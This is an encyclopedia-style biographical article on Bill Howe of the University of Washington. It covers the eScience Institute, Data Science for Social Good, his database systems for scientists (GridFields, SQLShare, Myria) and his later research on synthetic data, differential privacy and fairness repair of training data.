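# Bill Howe: from scientific databases to responsible data science at the University of Washington

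## Education, the eScience Institute and the move to the Information School

Bill Howe is a computer scientist and associate professor in the Information School at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle, with adjunct posts in computer science and electrical engineering. He spent his early career building database systems for oceanographers, astronomers and other scientists. From 2009 he helped build up the eScience Institute, which aims to spread data skills across the UW campus. In 2016 he joined the Information School, and his research moved towards privacy, fairness and, more recently, the reliability of AI. He describes his current aim on his homepage as making AI safer to use where market forces do little to make it safe, especially in the public sector and the sciences.

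### Databases and scientific data

A relational database is a system that stores data as tables of rows and columns and answers questions about them. Its design, the schema, fixes which tables there are, which columns each table has and what type of value (a number, a date, a piece of text) may go in each column. Users write their questions in SQL, the standard query language, in which they state what they want and leave the software to work out how to compute it. Suppose an oceanographer has a table, `samples`, with one row for each bottle of seawater and columns for the station, the depth in metres and the temperature. To get the average temperature near the surface at every station, she writes:

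`SELECT station, AVG(temperature) FROM samples WHERE depth < 10 GROUP BY station`

The query leaves the software to choose which rows to read first and how to share the work among processors. If the table is a thousand times larger next year, the software can choose another method without any change to the query.

Most scientists in the 2000s kept their data in files rather than databases. Their instruments and simulations wrote files, their analysis programs read them, and short scripts in between did whatever processing the current question required. This was reasonable, because a database needs a schema before anyone can load data, and researchers who are still finding out what matters keep adding columns and changing units. Someone also has to install and maintain the server, which is hard for a laboratory of five people. Some data, such as the output of an ocean model computed on an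 irregular mesh, fit poorly in tables.

Relying on scripts caused problems later. A script depends on the exact layout of its files, so renaming a column can break it, and joining one group's measurements to another's requires another program. Larger volumes of data made these problems worse. DeWeerdt's *Democratizing Big Data* describes SeaFlow, an instrument from Ginger Armbrust's oceanography laboratory at UW that analyses 15,000 marine microorganisms a second and produces up to 15 gigabytes a day on cruises that last for weeks. Research of this kind, which depends on managing and analysing large or varied data, is usually called eScience.

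### Training

Howe is a native of Atlanta, according to a profile in the UW Information School newsletter *Distinguished Alumnus Shaun Kane's career took a surprising turn* (2016). He earned a bachelor's degree in industrial and systems engineering at Georgia Tech in 1999. His CV then lists two years of consulting with Deloitte, Microsoft, the oilfield company Schlumberger and the software maker Siebel. In 2001 he became a graduate research assistant at Portland State University, where he wrote a doctoral thesis in computer science under the database researcher David Maier. The thesis was on GridFields, a way to manipulate the output of physical science simulations.

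Howe dates his doctorate to 2007 in his CV and to 2006 in a shorter biographical sketch. He may have finished the thesis in 2006 and received the degree in 2007, since his assistantship ended in 2006 and his college at Portland State gave the thesis its departmental dissertation award in May 2007. His next post, as a research scientist at Oregon Health and Science University, also began in 2007 according to the CV and 2006 according to the sketch. He worked there until 2009 at the Center for Coastal Margin Observation and Prediction, a National Science Foundation (NSF) centre.

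Microsoft Research gave him two Jim Gray seed grants, $40,000 in 2007 (2008 in the sketch) and $25,000 in 2010, for work that the eScience Institute describes as managing environmental data. Gray was a Microsoft database researcher who had also worked with scientists. Ed Lazowska, the UW computer scientist who later became Howe's director, recalls on his university page that Gray took part in the early stages of a project to lay 1,000 kilometres of instrumented cable on the Pacific seafloor.

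### The eScience Institute

UW's vice president for technology and its provost formed the institute in January 2008. According to the university's Institute of Translational Health Sciences (ITHS), they did so partly to compete for grants, because new sensors and robotic instruments were changing research and its funding, and a university without specialists in large data would lose ground. Lazowska served as founding director from 2008 to 2017. A founding statement from about 2008, which Sarah Stone quotes in *An integrative, university-wide approach to data science*, set the aim of making data techniques accessible "to researchers in the broadest imaginable range of fields". UW already had a model for such a body in its Center for Statistics in the Social Sciences, which lent statistical expertise to other departments.

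The eScience Institute began small. A visitor to the opening event wrote in Microsoft's *University of Washington eScience Institute Rollout Event* that the effort was "still spinning up", and Lazowska later said that the institute had run "on a shoestring". Howe and Lazowska together led a $750,000 Moore Foundation grant for 2010–2013 on data-intensive science "in the long tail", meaning the many small laboratories that have plenty of data and nobody to manage it. Microsoft Research paid for part of the database service that became SQLShare, according to the eScience Institute's *Partners & Sponsors*. Howe also brought in several NSF grants, including $800,000 for database services aimed at the same small laboratories.

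Sources differ on Howe's job titles in these years. His CV groups the founding associate directorship under 2009–2017, while his biographical sketch lists him as a senior scientist from 2009 to 2013 and founding associate director from 2013 to 2016. The sketch is probably more accurate about the start, since an old Coursera profile gives a third title, director of research for scalable data analytics, and the Information School also says he joined as a senior research scientist. The CV seems more accurate about the end date. The school wrote in autumn 2016 that Howe would continue as associate director, and the eScience Institute announced nine years after its founding that he and Lazowska were stepping down.

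Howe's duties at the institute are clearer than their dates. He ran operations, outreach and consulting for scientists, and developed the institute's programmes. He supervised its two senior administrators, Stone and Micaela Parker, who both had doctorates in oceanography. He also supervised a group of data scientists who mostly came from other subjects: Jake VanderPlas from astronomy, Ariel Rokem from neuroscience and Valentina Staneva from applied mathematics. He ran a scheme that gave more than ten projects in five departments access to Twitter data. He designed a new post in the university's computing department, director of cloud and data solutions, and recruited Rob Fatland from Microsoft Research to fill it.

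### The Moore-Sloan grant

The institute grew when the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation decided to fund data science at three universities. They started with fifteen candidates in late 2012, according to Xconomy's *Big Data Grant from Moore, Sloan Aims to Make Pi-Shaped Scientists* (2013), and chose UW, New York University (NYU) and the University of California, Berkeley. Lazowska led the UW team of more than a dozen faculty, and Howe was a co-principal investigator.

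Howe's CV and University of Washington biography both put the award at $32.8 million, very likely a slip for $37.8 million. UW Computer Science & Engineering's *UW, Berkeley, NYU collaborate on $37.8M data science initiative* (2013) gives the higher figure, as does the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation (2016), which funded the award. Katz's *Evaluation of the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments* reports a similar total, with $12.5 million going to each of the three universities over five years, or $37.5 million in all.

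For UW this meant about $2.5 million a year, on a campus that took in more than $1 billion a year in outside research money. The universities added funds of their own. Much of the purpose was to create careers, and Lazowska wanted posts for people who both did research and built tools. Universities promote scientists for papers, so someone who spends a year writing software that forty colleagues use may get little credit towards promotion. The term "pi-shaped" in Xconomy's headline describes a scientist with depth in two fields, like the two legs of the Greek letter. Washington Research Foundation gave another $9.3 million towards hiring faculty and postdoctoral fellows, and the NSF gave $2.8 million for an interdisciplinary graduate programme. The institute also got a meeting place, the Data Science Studio, in a former library on the sixth floor of the physics and astronomy building.

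Howe thought UW had started with an advantage because it could point to the statistics centre's history and a working institute. "Institutionally and culturally I think we are a bit ahead of the curve," he told DeWeerdt. The foundations hired the consultancy Abt Associates in 2015 to evaluate the whole undertaking. The three universities called it a "collaborative experiment" in the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments' *Creating Institutional Change in Data Science* (2025), a guide for academic leaders elsewhere.

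### The incubator and Data Science for Social Good

Howe founded the Data Science Incubator, which ran from 2014 to 2024, because the institute had too few data scientists to work with every laboratory on a large campus. Faculty, postdoctoral fellows, graduate students and research staff from any department could apply with a proposal of a page or two. Successful applicants each worked with one of the institute's data scientists for an academic quarter. By the time of the eScience Institute's *Winter 2022 Incubator* (2021), both partners gave about sixteen hours a week, the applicant put all the code online and presented the findings in public, and the data scientist became a co-author on any resulting paper. Co-authorship mattered for the data scientists, whose careers the Moore-Sloan grant was meant to secure.

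By late 2021 the incubator had taken 49 projects from 28 departments. One group tracked how deer react to wolves, using video collars and accelerometers. Another searched British government archives for the justifications officials had given for internment without trial. Others worked on forecasting dry thunderstorms and finding wildflowers in spectral images. These counts measure the programme's reach, but the evidence of what participants gained comes mainly from their own accounts. In the eScience Institute's *Data Science Incubator*, for example, a doctoral student, Stuart Ian Graham, credits the programme with data skills that carried over to other projects. The institute has since replaced the quarter-long sessions with an accelerator that, according to its *Data Science & AI Accelerator Program Details*, accepts proposals all year.

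In 2015 the eScience Institute used the third session of its incubator to try a new programme, Howe's Data Science for Social Good, which began that June. The institute's *Call for Proposals* asked for ten-week projects in urban science with a "social good" dimension. The programme borrowed from summer schemes at the University of Chicago and Georgia Tech. Eleven groups proposed projects and the institute accepted four, according to the University of Washington's *UW students put data science skills to use for social good* (2015). More than 140 students applied for sixteen places, and six high-school students joined those selected. About half of the interns arrived with little programming experience and learned through tutorials and on the job. They worked full-time in teams of four under the institute's data scientists. The Carpentries' *Data Science for Social Good* (2015), an account from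 the institute's side, adds that the students came to like the tools for tracking changes in code only after weeks of use.

The project on family homelessness shows what such a summer involved. The Gates Foundation and a Seattle nonprofit, Building Changes, wanted to know which combinations of services lead homeless families to permanent housing. The records came from three counties, which all used a federally mandated system but entered data differently and disagreed about what made a family. In at least one county, the household numbers were inconsistent. So the students first used clustering algorithms, which group similar records, to work out which people belonged to the same family. They then had to define a single episode of homelessness, because a family that moved from an emergency shelter into a rehousing programme appeared as several entries. They had to do both before they could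 draw the result, a diagram of the paths families took through the services. Joan Wang, a member of the team, said at the final presentation that getting the data into usable form had taken most of the summer, according to Xconomy's *Budding UW Data Scientists Use Their Powers for Social Good*.

The work had one concrete result straight away, when a county worker saw from the diagram that a provider's data were wrong and fixed them. Anne Martens of the Gates Foundation, which was a partner in the project, said that the work had already influenced the counties' decisions. She spoke within weeks of the project's end, too early to know whether more families had found homes.

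The other teams also built working tools. One analysed the costliest rides on King County's door-to-door bus service for disabled people, where a trip can cost ten times as much as on a regular bus. It also built a web page that finds a replacement vehicle when a bus breaks down. Another team joined Seattle's disconnected sidewalk map into a single network, so that an app could plan wheelchair routes around kerbs, construction sites and steep hills. A third mapped indicators of well-being by neighbourhood. The sidewalk project returned the next summer, with the aim of creating a shared layer of sidewalk data for other cities too.

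Demand rose in that second year, with 190 applicants for the sixteen places (Howe, 2016). The programme also began to emphasise data ethics explicitly, as Howe's own research was turning to the subject. In 2017 local television reported a student team's finding that a third of Seattle's drivers were cruising for parking or passengers. Others ran the programme after Howe left the institute's management. By 2024 fellows received $9,000 for the ten weeks (eScience Institute, *Student Fellows*). The programme closed after ten summers, with a total of 133 student fellows and 42 project leads (eScience Institute, *Data Science for Social Good*).

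### Courses and a degree

Howe reached his largest audience online, through Introduction to Data Science, a course he designed for Coursera, a company that hosts university courses on the web. He taught it in spring 2013 and summer 2014, and each run drew more than 100,000 people, according to his CV. In his biographical sketch he gives totals of over 200,000 registrants and 20,000 certificates, so roughly one in ten finished. Registering for such a course took only a moment, and many who did so never meant to complete it. A comparable course of the same period had a lower completion rate. *Data Analysis on Coursera* reports more than 185,000 enrolled and more than 6,000 completing over two runs in 2013, or about 3%. The two courses may have set different standards for passing, so the comparison is rough.

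Howe had taught data management on campus since 2010, and in 2012 he developed an introductory course in programming with data. He also founded two certificates for working adults, one in data science and one in cloud computing. He led curriculum design and hiring for the master's degree in data science, and became its first programme director and faculty chair. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported on the new degree in December 2015 as a response to demand in the job market.

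### Urban research and the Information School

By then cities had become a separate subject of Howe's work. The MacArthur Foundation gave him $300,000, starting in 2014, to plan a Seattle consortium for urban data science, and another $250,000, starting in 2016, to develop the Seattle MetroLab, which he directed with the city's chief technology officer, Michael Mattmiller. In 2015 he and colleagues obtained $750,000 from the UW provost for Urban@UW, a campus-wide organisation he co-founded that brings together people who build technical systems and people who study cities by qualitative methods.

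The work raised problems that Howe had met less often with astronomers and oceanographers. Records about people are sensitive, residents and officials without technical training need a say in what happens to the data, and results help a city only when planners and policy makers act on them. The Information School's profile of Howe describes his turn to these problems and quotes him explaining his autumn 2016 move to the school in the same terms: "I'm interested in shifting more toward applications, impact, and harder social problems." He added that the school was already doing that kind of work. Colleagues across the campus had kept telling him that he belonged there.

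According to the profile, Harry Bruce, the dean, wanted Howe for his expertise in databases and data management. The profile appeared in a newsletter for alumni and donors and is predictably favorable, but this reason fits the grants Howe had been winning for two years. The appointment also made him a regular faculty member. Until then he had been on the institute's staff, with an affiliate position in computer science.

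At the school he taught relational databases and, from 2017, a data science course whose title included "scaling", "applications" and "ethics". In 2023 he added a module on generative AI and replaced every assignment. His urban work continued under a new name, Urbanalytics, a group that drew on the eScience Institute, the university's demographers and the Urban@UW network. Howe also directed UW's part in the Cascadia Urban Analytics Cooperative, a partnership with the University of British Columbia and, according to his CV, Portland State. Microsoft gave him $500,000 for the cooperative over 2017–2019. The cooperative and the eScience Institute jointly ran the 2018 Data Science for Social Good summer program. Howe remained a senior data science fellow at the institute, which still lists him on its leadership page.

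## Database systems for scientists: GridFields, SQLShare and Myria

Until about 2017, much of Howe's research aimed to give scientists the benefits of a database without the work of setting one up. As a doctoral student, he developed GridFields for the output of ocean models. At UW, he and his colleagues built SQLShare, a web service for laboratories with many small tables, and Myria, which spread larger analyses over a cluster of computers.

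### GridFields and HaLoop

GridFields came out of work on CORIE, a system that measures and simulates the Columbia River estuary. The CORIE model covers the water surface from Baja California to Alaska with a mesh of about 55,000 polygons, which are much smaller near the river mouth than in the open ocean. It repeats this mesh at 62 depths, and about 830,000 of the resulting points lie in water rather than underground. The model calculates salinity, temperature and other quantities at each of these points for 96 moments in a day.

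Howe and Maier (2004), in *Algebraic Manipulation of Scientific Datasets*, explain why such output fits poorly in a database. On a regular grid, a value's position in the file identifies its neighbours. An irregular mesh has no such order, so a table must list the corners of every polygon and may repeat a corner's coordinates for each polygon that touches it. This can more than double the size of the database. Loading was also slow. Postgres, a free relational database, took over a minute to load one quantity for one time step, so a day's output of six quantities would have needed more than nine hours, close to the time the simulation itself took.

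Their answer was to let queries work on the mesh directly. A gridfield is a grid with values attached to its points, edges, polygons or solid cells. Formally it is a triple (G, k, f), where G is the grid, k is the dimension of the cells that carry data (0 for points, 2 for polygons) and f gives the value at each of those cells. Five main operators work on gridfields:

- *Bind* attaches data to a grid.
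- *Restrict* removes cells whose values fail a condition, along with any cells that would lose a corner as a result.
- *Merge* keeps the part that two grids have in common.
- *Cross product* combines two grids into one of higher dimension.
- *Aggregate* maps the cells of one grid onto another and summarises their values, for instance by averaging.

To draw the salinity near the river mouth, a program takes the cross product of the surface mesh and the depths, restricts the result to points above the riverbed, binds the salinity data, and restricts again to the region of interest. The operators obey algebraic laws that let the program change their order, so it can select the region first and build the three-dimensional grid only there.

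In Howe and Maier's tests, the reordered plan ran faster than a program based on a standard visualization library, except when the user wanted nearly the whole grid. Postgres was much slower than both unless the region was very small, even though its timings left out the time needed to send results to the user. Howe and Maier put the plans together by hand, so the tests show what reordering could gain, not that software could find the best order by itself. A year later, their paper *Retrofitting a Data Model to Existing Environmental Data* described how to treat existing files as gridfields without loading them into a database. Howe's thesis extended the tests to data from seismology and medicine.

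At UW he turned to programs that go over the same data many times. PageRank, for example, ranks web pages by repeatedly updating each page's score from the pages that link to it, while the table of links stays the same. Hadoop, then a popular free system for processing data on many machines, reloaded the links and sent them across the network on every pass. HaLoop, a modified version of Hadoop, keeps unchanging data on the machines that first processed them and sends the same work back to those machines on later passes. *HaLoop* (2010) reports that the system ran 1.85 times as fast as Hadoop on average, and that joining the changing data to the fixed data moved only 4% as much across the network. The first pass was slower, because HaLoop had to store the data for reuse, and one clustering method gained very little. Yingyi Bu led the work, with Howe, the UW database researcher Magdalena Balazinska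 and Michael Ernst.

### How SQLShare worked

Many laboratories kept their data in files even though it was simpler than CORIE's and already in rows and columns that suited a relational database. Howe and his colleagues suspected that the obstacle was how databases were packaged. From 2011 they ran SQLShare, a website where scientists could upload a file, query it and share the result without installing a server or designing a schema. Howe was first author of early papers on SQLShare, including one with Ginger Armbrust, the oceanographer behind SeaFlow. Howe's doctoral student Shrainik Jain led the main study of how people used it, with Dominik Moritz, Daniel Halperin, Howe and Lazowska.

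*SQLShare* (2016), by Jain, Moritz and colleagues, describes how the system loads a file that the user uploads as it is. The software tries different characters as column separators until the first rows all have the same number of columns. It then gives each column the narrowest type that fits those rows, such as integer if every value is a whole number. If a later row doesn't fit, perhaps because it contains the word "missing", the software changes the column to text and continues loading. It also pads short rows with blanks and makes up names for unnamed columns. About half of the uploaded tables lacked at least one column name, so a stricter system would have rejected many of them.

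SQLShare then creates a view of the new table. A view is a saved query that people can use like a table. The first view simply shows everything in the table (`SELECT * FROM T`), but it gives beginners a working query to edit. Saving an edited query under a new name creates another view, and the website presents both views and uploaded tables as "datasets". Nobody can alter an uploaded table, so users make every correction in a view and can undo it later. A dataset is private until its owner shares it with named colleagues or with everyone.

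Jain and colleagues give the example of nutrient measurements that arrive in several files, with wrong column names and words in place of some numbers. A scientist could clean them with four layers of views. Suppose that each file covers one day, that the nitrate readings are in a column named `column2`, and that the instrument writes `bad` when a reading fails. The first view renames the columns, so `column2` becomes `nitrate`. The second replaces `bad` with a null, the database's marker for a missing value, and turns the remaining text into numbers:

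`SELECT time, CAST(CASE WHEN nitrate = 'bad' THEN NULL ELSE nitrate END AS float) AS nitrate FROM day1_renamed`

She writes these two views for each file. The third view stacks the cleaned files into one dataset, and the fourth groups that dataset by hour and averages each group. An hour with readings of 4.0, `bad` and 6.0 gets an average of 5.0, because SQL ignores nulls when it computes an average.

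A script could do the same job, but views keep each step visible and connected to the next. A colleague who doubts an hourly average can open the views beneath it to see how she treated failed readings. When another day's file arrives, she cleans it the same way and adds it to the third view, and the hourly averages include it automatically. Some people need figures that stay fixed, so SQLShare also let users save a snapshot.

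Users who wanted to apply the same cleaning to many files had to copy and paste the view and change the table name each time. Sharing could also fail when a view depended on another user's data. If Ana shared a view of her private table with Ben, and Ben built his own view on it and shared that with Carla, Carla got an error because the chain of permissions ran through two owners.

### What the query log showed

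Over four years, 591 users ran 24,275 queries on SQLShare. Because the service ran on a commercial cloud, it never needed more than one developer at a time. About 56% of the datasets were views users had derived from other datasets. About 37% were public, although the default was private, and more than 10% of queries used someone else's data. The twelve most active users stopped querying the great majority of their datasets within ten days of the first query. This supports the team's view of why scientists had avoided databases, since few people would design a schema for data they needed for a week.

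Relatively few datasets involved cleaning like that in the nutrient example. About 16% involved renaming columns, but of the 4,535 derived datasets, only about 220 involved replacing special values with nulls, 200 converting types and 100 stacking files. Jain and colleagues found these cases by searching for particular SQL expressions, so the true numbers may be higher.

Jain and colleagues also compared the SQLShare queries with those in the log of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), an astronomical survey with a public database. The SDSS log held about 7 million queries, but only around 200,000 had different text, since many came from programs or sample queries. The researchers then removed the constants, so that queries differing only in values such as numbers counted as one template. This left 686 templates for SDSS and 15,199 for SQLShare, even though the SQLShare log held only 25,052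 queries (slightly more than the study's main total). The most complex SQLShare queries also used almost twice as many different operations as the most complex SDSS ones.

This is good evidence that scientists with little database experience could write varied and sometimes difficult SQL, but weaker evidence that SQLShare's features caused the variety. SDSS users all query one fixed set of tables, while SQLShare users brought their own, and queries on different tables will nearly always differ. One result suggests that SQLShare's queries were less diverse than those of SDSS. Jain and colleagues estimated how much running time a system could save by reusing earlier results, and took a low figure as a sign of diversity. The figure was 14% for SDSS and 37% for SQLShare, yet they concluded that it confirmed SQLShare's greater diversity.

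The study was also not a controlled trial, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. They put a service online and recorded what happened, so they could not tell whether the same scientists would have done as well with scripts. They surveyed all users, and 33 replied. Of these, 18 said no other tool would meet their needs, six thought another database would do, and nine suggested tools such as programming notebooks. The 33 were probably among the keenest users, since those who had uploaded a single file and never returned had little reason to answer.

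The query log may stay useful longer than the survey. The team published it with users' permission, and at the time knew of only one other public collection of real SQL queries, the SDSS log. According to the University of Washington eScience Institute's *SQLShare and VizDeck Publications*, the paper won a reproducibility award, though Howe's CV does not list the award.

### Myria

SQLShare was not meant for large data. At the time of the study, the whole service held 143 gigabytes, which SeaFlow alone could produce in ten days at sea. In 2012 the UW database group began working with the eScience Institute on Myria, a system for larger analyses. An NSF grant of almost $3 million to Howe, Balazinska and Dan Suciu, another UW database researcher, helped pay for it. Halperin, who worked under Howe as a researcher from 2013 to 2016, was first author of a 2014 paper demonstrating the system. *The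 Myria Big Data Management and Analytics System and Cloud Service* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account. The paper lists sixteen authors but does not identify who built which part, so Howe's technical contribution is hard to separate from the rest.

Users wrote their analyses in Python or in MyriaL, the team's own language. A MyriaL program is a list of steps, each of which computes a table and names it. Steps can go inside a loop. To find the separate groups in a social network, for example, a program first gives each person a different number. It then replaces each person's number with the lowest among their own and their neighbours' numbers, and repeats this until nothing changes. Everyone in a connected group then has the same number. The team had planned a language based on logical rules, but they kept writing loops when they sketched programs on a whiteboard,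 so they built a language with loops instead.

MyriaX, Myria's own engine, divides the data among many workers, each with its own memory. Queries that join several large tables are hard for it. Wang and colleagues searched 4.5 million links between Twitter accounts for every triangle, or three accounts linked in a ring. The usual method first joins the links in pairs to get every two-step path. It then sends this much longer list across the network and checks which paths have a third link that completes the triangle.

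MyriaX avoids the long list by assigning each worker a position in a three-dimensional grid, with one coordinate for each corner of the triangle. With 64 workers, the grid is 4 × 4 × 4, and a fixed rule gives every account a number from 1 to 4. For a link between the first and second corners, the two accounts' numbers give two of the three coordinates, and the engine copies the link to the four workers that share them. It does the same for the other two sides. Exactly one worker then receives all three sides of any given triangle and can find it on its own.

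In tests with 8 to 64 workers, this was much faster than the usual method. Even with the usual method, Myria beat Spark, a widely used system for large-scale data processing, though Wang and colleagues do not give an overall ratio. Myria's lead in the triangle test did not always carry over to other tasks. When they looked for connected groups among 221 million links, Myria was only about as fast as Spark when all the workers had to finish each pass together, but it did better when they could run ahead.

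Myria could also send work to other engines, including Spark, the array database SciDB and Radish, which another of Howe's doctoral students, Brandon Myers, helped to develop. To do this, a compiler called RACO broke a program into basic table operations and rewrote them with hundreds of rules. One of these rules is for matrix multiplication. A table can hold a matrix with one row for each non-zero entry, giving its position and value. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product AB is the sum of A(*i*,*k*) × B(*k*,*j*) over all *k*, so a database can compute the product by joining the two tables on *k* and then summing for each pair (*i*, *j*). The rule replaces this join and sum with SciDB's built-in matrix multiplication.

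Wang and colleagues squared three matrices taken from real web and social networks and found that the fastest engine depended on the matrix. MyriaX was fastest on the smallest and Radish on the middle one. Both ran out of memory on the largest, where CombBLAS, a specialist library that was not among Myria's engines, was fastest. The researchers took this as a reason to build a compiler that picks the engine to suit the task. RACO did not yet do this, and by default it ran each operation where the data already were, moving data only when an operation needed tables from two engines.

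### Use and closure

Armbrust's laboratory was the first to use Myria. Its instruments shine light through seawater and record how each particle absorbs and refracts it, which helps identify the microbes. The laboratory used Myria to clean and calibrate these measurements, try out ways of classifying the organisms and track their abundance over time. The team was somewhat surprised that table operations were enough for the whole analysis. Astronomers later used Myria to trace how galaxies had merged, and neuroscientists ran their existing Python code inside it to process brain scans.

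These groups used Myria for particular projects but not for the rest of their work. Wang and colleagues report that scientists still did not turn to a database when they started on new data. Users cared less about speed than about having a service that was always available, with clear error messages and examples close to their own problems. They seldom tuned a script once it ran. They also had large collections of tested Python code that they did not want to rewrite. These are the developers' own impressions, but they are easy to believe because they make the speed tests in the same paper look less important.

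Running the service was also a problem. The team's own 76-worker cluster was always on, but users competed for it and its hard disks kept failing. After moving to Amazon's cloud, the team could afford to keep only a small service running, and anyone with more data had to start a separate cluster. The project ended in August 2018, according to the University of Washington's *Myria Big Data as a Service*. By then, Halperin had left for Google. The code remained public, and the team offered to keep answering questions with its limited resources.

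Howe also worked on visualization with Jeffrey Heer and Moritz, a doctoral student he and Heer co-advised. Their paper on Draco, which expresses chart design guidelines as constraints that software can apply, won a best-paper award at the InfoVis conference in 2018 (Howe's CV says 2019). With Suciu, he later studied how to repair databases so that algorithms trained on them treat people more fairly.

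## Research on privacy, fairness and data equity

Around the time he joined the Information School, Howe began speaking about the harm that data systems can do. In 2016 he was an invited speaker at "Data, Responsibly", a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In 2017 he gave a talk with the same title to the school's founding board. That August he joined a roundtable on "smart cities" with Representative Suzan DelBene, Michael Mattmiller and several company executives. According to the Information School's *iSchool's Bill Howe urges responsible use of data in 'smart cities'*, he told GeekWire that he liked "the idea of shifting decisions from humans to algorithms", which work at larger scale and may be more objective. But he warned that they can "amplify a little bit of the institutional bias we have in the data".

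Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) argue in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* that database researchers may be able to address bias in data. Bias can enter or grow when people choose sources, transform the data and make assumptions in training a model, and the first two are ordinary database work. Privacy was the other problem, because agencies often could not share records that outside researchers could have used to help them.

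Howe's main collaborators were Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at Drexel University who later moved to NYU, and H. V. Jagadish of the University of Michigan. The NSF gave the three of them and Gerome Miklau of the University of Massachusetts $1.5 million for 2017–2021 to work on responsible data management. Another $2 million followed in 2019 for systems designed around data equity, meaning fairness in who is represented in data, who can use it and who gains or loses from its use.

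### Synthetic data and differential privacy

An agency that shares records carelessly may break the law or lose the trust of the people it serves. In *Synthetic Data for Social Good* (2017), Howe, Stoyanovich and colleagues point out that a formal sharing agreement can prevent this, but may take more than a year and requires the parties to specify their project before they know what they want to do. Howe and his colleagues propose that researchers start with synthetic data, artificial records with statistical properties similar to the real ones, and move to the real data once an agreement is in place.

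Their tool for this, DataSynthesizer, has three parts. DataDescriber reads the private table, identifies each column's type, and summarises how the values are distributed and how the columns are related. It then adds random noise to this summary. DataGenerator draws artificial rows from the noisy summary. ModelInspector displays the summary so that the data's owner can check its accuracy and adjust the settings. In *DataSynthesizer*, Ping, Stoyanovich and Howe (2017) considered the tool's distinguishing feature to be that the owner can start without choosing any settings. Haoyue Ping, the lead author, was then at Drexel.

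The noise is there to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what is released. Let X and X′ be two tables that differ by one record, and let M be the random procedure that turns a table into a published result. M is differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ R] + δ

The data owner chooses ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The second number, δ, is a tiny allowance for failure and can be zero.

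Suppose a shelter wants to publish how many of its families include a disabled person. The true count is 42, and it would be 41 without one particular family. A standard method adds noise that makes the chance of publishing a number near r proportional to e^(−ε|r − count|). With ε = 1, the chance of publishing about 45 is proportional to e^−3 if the family is in the table and e^−4 if it is not. The family's presence makes that result e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely, which is the most the method allows when ε = 1. The published number is off by 1 on average. If the shelter chooses ε = 0.1, the family can change the chance of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, but the average error rises to 10.

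Small groups lose the most accuracy, because an error of 10 matters far more in a count of 42 than in a count of 42,000. A synthetic table is also harder to protect than a single count, because the many numbers in its summary must share one privacy limit. The more relationships the summary includes, the noisier each one becomes.

The main objection to synthetic data is that an analyst may miss a pattern that the noise added for privacy has erased, or find one that it has created, and the privacy guarantee doesn't protect against either mistake. Howe and his master's student Luke Rodriguez defended the approach in *In Defense of Synthetic Data* (2019). They argue that people who call synthetic data second-rate assume that the real data are clean and unbiased, which they rarely are. Many uses also need little accuracy. For example, a programmer building software for a homelessness agency mainly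 needs to know which columns the data have and what kinds of values they hold.

Rodriguez and Howe also want computer scientists to test algorithms on synthetic records about homelessness or education, since the public datasets they normally use cover subjects such as wine quality. They say the detail lost to noise does not matter here, because the researchers are evaluating an algorithm, not studying homelessness. This argument is less convincing, because one algorithm may beat another by making better use of that detail, and the paper has no experiments that test this.

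Rodriguez and Howe's boldest suggestion is to deliberately remove some patterns from synthetic data. Historical records show white men earning more than other groups, and a model trained on those records may learn to expect this. Removing the pattern from the synthetic data would also keep analysts from seeing it there and taking it as meaningful, which correcting the model would not do. Anyone studying the pay gap would still need the original data. Rodriguez and Howe want subject experts and representatives of the people in the data to decide openly which patterns to remove.

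### Repairing unfair training data

*Interventional Fairness*, which won the best paper award at the SIGMOD database conference in 2019, gave a more exact account of which patterns to remove. Babak Salimi of UW led the work, with Rodriguez, Howe and Dan Suciu. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), an extended version named after their software, starts from the failure of a common remedy. Deleting the column for race or gender before training does not work because other columns can reveal the same information. A postcode, for example, often indicates race.

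Statistical tests of fairness have problems too, because two reasonable tests can conflict. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can pass both tests.

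Overall rates can also mislead. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants, and a comparison within departments showed a slight bias in favour of women.

Salimi and colleagues therefore define fairness by cause and effect. Let S be the protected attribute, such as gender, let O be the decision, and let K be a set of other attributes. The notation do(S = 1) means setting S to 1 by intervention, as in an experiment, and letting everything that depends on it respond. A procedure is fair with respect to K if, for every decision o and every setting k,

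Pr(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = Pr(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k))

Interventional fairness requires the equation to hold for every possible K. Berkeley's admissions would fail this test because gender affected admission through the choice of department. Most people would accept that influence, so the researchers let users label some attributes "admissible", meaning that the protected attribute may affect the decision through them. The equation then has to hold only when K includes all the admissible attributes. The researchers call this weaker condition justifiable fairness.

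They illustrate it with two imaginary colleges, where department is the only admissible attribute. Their percentages give these numbers if 100 men and 100 women apply to each college:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| College I, department B | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| College II, department A | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| College II, department B | 40 of 90 | 10 of 50 |

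The causal definition correctly classes College I as unfair. The college admits 32 men and 32 women, but its departments choose applicants by their hobbies, which depend on gender, so department A favours men and department B favours women. The definition also correctly classes College II as fair, because the college admits everyone who is qualified and nobody else. Half of each sex is qualified, but women have lower admission rates in both departments because qualified men and women apply to them in different proportions.

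Applying the definition directly would require a full map of causes, which users seldom have. Capuchin requires only the list of admissible attributes. It changes the training data until, among people with the same admissible values, the outcome is statistically independent of all other attributes. If a department admitted 6 of 10 men and 4 of 8 women, removing two admitted men from the data would make the rate 4 of 8 for both, while adding two admitted women would make it 6 of 10 for both. Finding the smallest set of changes is very hard in general, so Salimi and colleagues tried several methods. One uses a solver to choose which of all possible rows to include while keeping as much of the original data as it can.

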